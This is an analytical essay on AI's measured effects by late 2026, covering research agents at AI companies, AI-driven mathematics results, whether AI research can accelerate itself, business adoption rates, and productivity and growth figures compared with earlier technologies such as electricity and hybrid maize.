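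The most recent counts are also the least reliable, because a noun from 2025 needs ten papers in 2026 to count as established and the data end in December 2025. Lu and colleagues report that the number of living nouns has begun to fall in the period of large language models, but they accept that it's too early to be sure.

To show that breakthroughs exhaust later ideas, Lu and colleagues would need evidence that less variety led to fewer or smaller breakthroughs, which even a perfect count wouldn't provide. They have two dated breakthroughs in AI after which to measure a decline, plus a similar pattern in structural biology. AI's history so far suggests the opposite. The Transformer came five years after AlexNet drew researchers to deep learning, and reasoning models came after the field had converged on the Transformer. A burst of new words followed by a lull could also occur because researchers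 name the parts of a new method first and then spend years improving them, which is how maize breeders got most of their gains.

Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient, since Kuhn described most science as work within a single paradigm. Thousands of people working on one design will find refinements that a scattered field would miss. But they argue that a field can converge while still protecting some variety, and that it should, because nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from. Neural networks, for example, survived for decades as a minority interest.

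How many people it takes to sustain an alternative is unknown, and the share of a field working on it is a poor guide to whether there are enough. If a field doubles in size while the share working outside AI falls from 60 to 45 per cent, the number of people outside AI still grows by half. Attention does seem to be narrowing. It is reasonable to worry that ideas are running out, but there is little evidence of that so far.

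Lu's team also simulated a rule, adopted by several conferences, that people who submit more papers must review more. Accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the most prolific authors. But the simulated reviewers weighted taste much more heavily than quality, so the result shows only that the rule could narrow a field.

### Research agents at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how the company's researchers used AI agents. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June they had done less work in total than people. OpenAI judged that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a very small part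 of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46 per cent without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

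Some of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for running trained models. If a team gave its agents equal numbers of the two, they would succeed 52 per cent of the time. If three-quarters of the tasks were checks, they would succeed 66 per cent of the time, without being any better at either kind of task.

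In the November report, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, though they also criticised the agents' research judgement. These are recollections from inside one company, but they suggest that agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

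### More code, but how many more discoveries?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

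Suppose a researcher spends half the time writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times faster, work that took ten hours takes 5.6, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. Even instant coding would only double the output. But as comments on Kwa's post point out, if the mix of work stayed the same, the amount of code would no more than double either. An eightfold rise in code means either that researchers have found ways to replace other work with code, or that they now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One commenter described something like the second, on a team that could test product ideas faster and more cheaply but found good ones about as often as before.

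Experiments are closer to discovery than code is, but counting them has a similar problem. A team that can run only ten experiments will choose the ten most promising, so if it can run 40, the other 30 will be ones it ranked lower. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but noted that it also had much more compute. Grendel1209 (2026), a reader commenting on the November charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, observed that code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If that is right, something other than writing code was holding experiments back.

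METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures results rather than activity. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

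This is the best evidence that agents speed up discovery, but outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's figures are a reason to doubt the speed-up, since a company with similar agents should show a similar one.

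### New results in mathematics

Mathematics offers a clearer test of whether AI can find something new, because open problems have no known answers. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, solving or making progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

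In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases, made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

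This is strong evidence that systems built largely by scaling can produce new ideas. Many of the proofs may combine existing techniques, as many human proofs do, but people had failed for decades to find these combinations.

Epoch AI's November tests of six models on its own staff's work had much less favorable results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

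The difference probably depends largely on how easily results can be checked. A model working on a theorem can try many approaches, and a proof checker will reject every one that fails. No program can check whether a research report has found the interesting result, and a model that overrates its own work can't judge that well either. AI research falls somewhere in between. A training run gives a new method a clear score, but each run uses compute, and the score from a small run can be misleading.

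### Can AI research speed itself up?

Better AI systems could do research faster, which would produce still better systems. Whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips depends largely on the return to research, which is the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. He also pointed out that Intel had long used its computers to design better chips, and had made steady rather than explosive progress.

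A simplified calculation shows why the exact difficulty matters. Suppose it took one unit of research to build the first system, which does one unit of research a year. Each new system is twice as capable as the last and works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes is then:

| Total research needed for each doubling of capability | Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
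| Grows 4-fold | 0.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Grows 2-fold | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Grows 1.4-fold | 2 | 5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |

Naam's argument amounts to saying that the return is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research effort by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates that leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the number of AI chips 3.3-fold. If research effort grew threefold, and efficiency also grew threefold, as Ho's 2024 study found, the return is 1. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold, the figure they cite from Gundlach's team for models at frontier scale, the return is log 2.5 / log 3, or about 0.8. With Ho's more recent guess of tenfold, it is 2.1. Different estimates of past algorithmic progress therefore lead to different conclusions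 about whether AI research could accelerate by itself.

The return is only part of the condition, because better algorithms must also make models more capable, and more capable models must make research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, that makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at the threshold. The figure has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

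Tadepalli argues that a single measure of capability hides two separate requirements. AI systems must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, and they must do them with less and less compute. If the share does not grow, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. By Tadepalli's figures, unlimited automated labour could multiply research by at most 5.9 if AI can do half of the tasks, and by at most 366 if it can do 90 per cent. If the compute needed for each task does not fall, companies spread the same chips over more tasks and gain little.

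Each requirement has its own return, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with the efficiency estimate ranging from 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements were met in 49 per cent of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

These models weaken Naam's example more than his argument. Intel's computers did only some of its designers' tasks, so its history is weak evidence about a system that could do nearly all of them. But both models include his main point, that each improvement is harder to find than the last, and on current estimates this could still prevent a self-sustaining acceleration.

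### The compute needed to test ideas

Tadepalli's calculation includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute for their experiments. This omission could be serious, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

If agents propose ten times as many methods and the company has no more chips, it must either leave nine out of ten untested or test each one with a tenth of the compute. Smaller tests could miss improvements whose benefits depend on scale, such as the Transformer. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the only attempt to estimate how far researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

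Compute already seems to have been scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, for security reasons, the company restricted where its Astra model could run. The next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed. OpenAI concluded that researchers will find other uses for compute when they can't use it as planned. This would make sense if they had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on.

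So 49 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the chance that software alone could drive an acceleration. But companies are still buying chips, so AI research can speed up considerably even if software alone would not be enough.

### Buying ideas with compute

Research agents make it harder to separate the effects of ideas and scale. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. If agents like these find a method that cuts training compute tenfold, the usual calculation will attribute the whole saving to better algorithms, because it includes the compute used to train the final model but not the compute used to find the method.

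The distinction between new ideas and scale is still useful for a single model, since we can ask how well an older method would have done with the same training budget. It is less useful for explaining where ideas come from, because reasoning models depended on both new ideas about training and large budgets, and companies have since used compute to produce hundreds of mathematical results with them.

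Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of AI companies' research spending goes to running models that do research. Until companies publish this data, outsiders can't rule out that a rising share of progress from "ideas" partly reflects more compute used to look for them.

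## How far AI has spread and what it has changed by the end of 2026

Few workplaces use AI as heavily as the companies that build it, but a great many people use it a little. OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide. Alphabet said a month later that more than a billion people used its Gemini app each month. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added.

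Much of this use is light. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57 per cent of American adults told the Census Bureau in June 2025 that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The most common use was looking for information. Only 4.5 per cent said they had used AI instead of hiring someone.

### How many firms use it

The Census Bureau also surveys American businesses every two weeks. In November 2025 it changed its question from whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes to the old question rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The new wording immediately raised the share to about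 18 per cent. It has since risen to almost 25 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Other researchers get much higher figures by measuring AI use differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the Census survey but weights firms by number of staff, so large firms count for more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census survey with a survey of workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments that businesses made through the finance company Ramp. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the exact share, along with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The British figure comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

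| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by number of staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| UK firms with ten or more staff using any AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data paying for an AI product | September 2026 | 56% |
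| Firms using AI, according to executives | Early 2026 | 69% |
| Organisations using AI regularly, according to McKinsey's respondents | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to how many American firms use AI, because its sample represents all of them. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less, which lowers the overall figure. McKinsey's sample leans towards large organisations, with more than a third of respondents working for ones with over $1 billion in revenue.

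### Why counting users overstates adoption

Griliches measured the spread of hybrid maize in acres, so a farmer who tried hybrid seed on a tenth of his land added only that tenth to the total. Devine measured electric motors by the share of factory power they supplied. A comparable figure for AI would be the share of work that people do with it. Counting users gives equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who runs agents all day.

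Many more people and firms use AI than use it heavily. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov's survey used AI regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If the 41 per cent of American workers who use generative AI also averaged 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, they would be using it for about 1.5 per cent of all working hours (0.41 × 1.5 / 40). In Britain, the ONS found that only 10 per cent of the firms with AI used it extensively, which is 3.5 per cent of all firms with ten or more staff.

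Tractors were also expensive, so buying one was good evidence that the owner meant to use it. Many AI services are free, and ONS reports that free software is the most common way for firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality to get AI. It also found that 55 per cent of employees used AI for work or education, well above the share of firms that used it, perhaps because many employees use AI when their employers have not adopted it.

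### How fast it is spreading

Griliches's curve makes it possible to compare speeds. On that curve, the logarithm of the share already reached divided by the distance left to the ceiling rises by b each year. Two dated shares are therefore enough to estimate b, if one assumes a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the American figures of 17.3 per cent in November 2025 and 24.6 per cent about 0.88 years later give

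b = [ln(0.246 / 0.754) − ln(0.173 / 0.827)] / 0.88 ≈ 0.50

The British figures, which rose from 12 to 35 per cent between September 2023 and June 2026, give the same value. So do the answers to the old American question, at least roughly. The same calculation for electricity uses the figures from Damron and Devine:

| Technology | Measure | Speed, b | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
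| Hybrid maize in Iowa | Share of maize land | 1.02 | 4 |
| Hybrid maize in Alabama | Share of maize land | 0.51 | 9 |
| AI in the US and UK | Share of firms | 0.50 | 9 |
| Electricity in North Carolina, 1905–26 | Share of cotton mills | 0.22 | 20 |
| Electric motors in the US, 1909–29 | Share of factory power | 0.12 | 37 |

The cotton mills are the fairest comparison, because Damron counted any use of electricity, as the surveys count any use of AI. By that measure, AI is spreading more than twice as fast as electricity did in the mills. If the American rate continued, 90 per cent of firms would use AI by about 2033. But the American series under the new question covers less than a year, and nobody knows what share of firms will eventually use AI. A lower final share would mean that AI was approaching it faster.

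### More code than finished software

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled, and the share that someone later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the developers' output was worth twice as much, because the order gave them a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

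Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep pace with releases, so the additional releases may have been of little use to anyone.

A simple calculation shows how so much of the gain can disappear. Suppose developers write code 2.8 times as fast, which is a rise of 180 per cent, and nothing else about their work changes. If writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release, releases rise by a factor of

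1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. The two results are therefore consistent if writing code was a little over a third of the work, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing were the rest. The real process was surely less tidy. But at that share, faster coding alone could not have raised releases by more than about 56 per cent, even if coding took no time.

In most other firms the effects are small or absent. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent of American firms in the Census survey saw no effect on total employment over six months, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. Most firms in that survey weren't using AI, so the figure understates the effect on those that were.

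American executives in another survey were more positive. They reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*). The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

### Scientific papers and scientific results

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. They looked for trends that changed direction after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

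The clearest change was in vocabulary. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 became rarer, including "good". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. But papers did not become less technical, and most trends in their structure continued. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before 2022, as Lu's team also found. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike after 2022, largely because journals had added standard passages about licences and authors' contributions.

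These results show that scientists had not greatly changed how they write up their work. They don't show whether the work had become more important, since a paper with a major discovery has much the same sections and references as one without. In mathematics, for example, vocabulary changed least of the five fields, but in 2026, just after the study's papers end, AI helped to settle 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months.

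*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) studied AI as a research method, using a language model to classify the methods described in a collection of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. Use of AI had grown exponentially since 2015, but researchers applied it mostly to a few topics close to computer science. Papers that used AI received more citations. Journals also retracted them more often, except in computer science and some physical sciences. The paper concludes that AI had not yet transformed science as a whole.

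By late 2026, AI appears to have transformed a few scientific fields, while many others have so far gained only new tools. Protein science is one of the transformed fields, and half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for using AI to predict protein structures.

### Building data centres and using them

AI affects the economy in two ways that are easy to confuse. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, even if the centre never makes anyone more productive. Productivity gains appear later, as people who use AI produce more per hour.

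Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that this spending will average 3.63 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the railway, motorway or telecommunications booms.

Yet Furman estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP. Share prices also rose during the boom, making people richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

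Some of the new construction also displaced other investment, because higher demand pushed up interest rates. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve economic model he used tends to show small responses. The true effect could therefore be larger, though imports would still limit it.

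None of this includes productivity gains, which Furman calls "debatable and not large". *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, has the newest official figures. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 per cent since 1947.

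Productivity figures for single quarters are almost useless for this purpose. Quartz (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 0.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6 per cent for the third quarter, which BLS revised to 4.9 per cent a month later.

Productivity growth has improved since 2019, but AI probably explains little of the improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, points out that most of the change came before generative AI had spread. Growth in total factor productivity, which also allows for investment, has slowed recently, from 1.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.

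Some economists were more optimistic about the same period. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson saw a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as the start of the J-curve's rising phase, when earlier uncounted investment pays off. By March, Imas also saw signs of AI in the data, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* But total factor productivity should grow faster in that phase, and the official figure for 2025, published later in March, showed slower growth. That figure is preliminary, so the optimists could still be right about 2025.

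Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to growth in output per hour since 2019, according to Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Output per hour rose by about 17 per cent over that time, so AI would account for around a thirtieth of the increase. Figures for AI use give a similar estimate, since total output rises by 0.5 per cent if workers use AI in 1.5 per cent of their hours and produce a third more in those hours. Both inputs are guesses, but the national effect could be much larger only if people used AI far more, or gained far more from it, than the surveys suggest.

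### The case for "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected something like this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, at a pace set by people and institutions, as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did.

They separate four steps that discussions of AI often run together:

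1. Researchers develop better methods, such as a new language model.
2. Companies build products that are reliable enough for a particular job.
3. Individuals start using them.
4. Organisations change their procedures, training and rules to benefit fully.

Progress can be very fast at the first step and slow at the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think the second step is also slow in areas where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a program that American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. The program took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it did best on patients whom somebody had already diagnosed.

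They also anticipated the argument that user numbers show how far AI has spread. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Rinehart (2026) made the same comparison with tractors and electric motors to the US Senate's banking committee in June.

One reply is that software can spread faster than machines. A mill owner who wanted electricity needed motors, wiring and often a dam nearby, whereas most offices already have what they need to use a language model. Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors and lawyers were already using AI widely, even though Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution in those professions.

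The stronger reply is that AI can do some of the co-invention itself. Banks were slow to leave the mainframe because people had to rewrite old programs and design new procedures. An AI agent can rewrite a program, draft a procedure and teach staff how to follow it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. In the earlier example, a bank had to spend $15 million on a move that would save it $3 million a year. If programming accounted for $9 million of that and agents cut it to $1 million, the bank would recover its money in a little over two years instead of five.

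The other $6 million would go to retraining staff and running the old and new systems side by side until managers trust the new one. Agents can do less to reduce these costs. Somebody also has to decide what the bank wants and take responsibility if something goes wrong. The results from Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggest that such work already limits the gains from AI in the software industry, where AI can do most of the other work.

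Two-fifths of British firms with ten or more staff told the ONS they had faced no barriers to adopting AI in the previous three months. Among firms that did report barriers, a lack of expertise was one of the most common. In earlier research, firms also had trouble identifying a use for AI. An AI model can supply some of this knowledge, so these barriers may weaken as models improve, and overcoming them does not seem to require forty years of constructing new buildings.

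So far, the reply is right that first use has spread quickly, more than twice as fast as electricity did in the cotton mills. But the effects remain small despite very rapid progress in the models, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The share of firms that use AI extensively would be the best figure for deciding between them. If AI really does much of its own co-invention, that share should rise quickly from its current level in Britain, which was 3.5 per cent the only time the ONS asked about it.

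### Applying the tests

| Test | Result for AI in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Break in method | Yes | High |
| Dated spread | Fast for any use, low for heavy use | High for any use, medium for heavy use |
| Growth accounting | Perhaps 0.1 percentage points a year | Medium |
| Counterfactual cost | Probably below Fogel's estimate for rail freight | Low |
| Change in growth rate | None that AI clearly caused | High for the past, low as a guide to the future |
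| Rupture talk | Common, though many forecasts of ability were too cautious | High |

Before 2018, translating a document, writing a program and answering a legal question each needed separate software, if any software could do it. One language model can now do all three, which is a large change from earlier software.

**Growth accounting.** Furman's estimate of half a percentage point is about 0.08 points a year if spread evenly over the years since 2019, or about 0.13 if nearly all of it came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Either figure is roughly ten times what steam added to British growth in its first four decades, and between a third and a half of what computer hardware added in the early 1990s. The comparison with steam shows only the approximate size, because Furman's estimate is a judgement while the steam estimates are based on recorded costs and horsepower.

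Fogel's social saving, the extra cost of getting the same output without a technology, overstates the benefit of AI because people use much more of a service once it is cheap. Suppose a company used to pay for 100 changes to its software at $500 each, and now buys 280 at $100 each. The social saving is $400 × 280, or $112,000, more than twice the company's old budget. The company saves $40,000 on the 100 changes it would have bought anyway. The other 180 were worth less than $500 each to it, so the true benefit is between $40,000 and $112,000.

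If AI has raised output by about half a per cent, losing it would lower output by about as much, compared with Fogel's upper estimate of 4.7 per cent for losing rail freight in 1890. This leaves out the value of free services to people who use them at home, and of anything that had no price before AI. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so nobody can say what a proof would have cost without AI.

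**Change in growth rate.** The economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to tell whether computing was about to make growth accelerate without limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of computing halves relative to everything else, spending on it relative to everything else changes by a factor of

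2^(σ − 1)

With σ at 0.5, the factor is 0.71, so computing's share of the economy shrinks however cheap computing gets, and slower-growing industries hold back total growth. With σ at 1.5, the factor is 1.41, so computing's share grows and total growth moves towards the growth rate of computing.

Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear if σ is above 1. He found most of them missing, and the others were developing so slowly that any acceleration was still many decades away. BLS and Furman supply newer American figures for four of them:

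| Sign of acceleration | Latest evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | 2.3% a year since 2019, 2.2% since 1947 | No |
| A growing share of income for owners of capital | Workers' share is 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
| Computing as a growing share of investment | Data centres and equipment have grown while other investment fell | Yes |
| Faster wage growth | Hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation in the past year | No |

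The two positive signs are weak evidence of what Nordhaus had in mind. Workers' share of income can fall for many reasons, and the investment reflects what companies hope AI will earn. Customers still spend little on AI. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year, which would be only 0.3 per cent of American GDP even if all their customers were American.

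This test is also the slowest to show a change, because it would be very hard to tell an economy that had begun to grow faster in 2026 from one that had a good year.

Official forms now contain what Haigh calls "rupture talk". Since October 2026, the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". An executive order required the new name. The change may distort the best data series on AI adoption if some firms that use a chatbot don't think of it as superintelligence.

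Executives who buy AI for their companies expect much less. Those whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed thought it would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over three years. Economists disagree more widely. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Daron Acemoglu, who finds it hard to arrive at very large gains for the whole economy, and Brynjolfsson, who thinks massive gains are possible.

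Todd's comparison of forecasts shows that strong claims about what AI would be able to do have mostly held up better than cautious ones. But claims about how soon everyone else will benefit still resemble Worthington's predictions of 1953. Furman told Yicai that he expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour would double in 28 years at his rate and in a little over seven at theirs.
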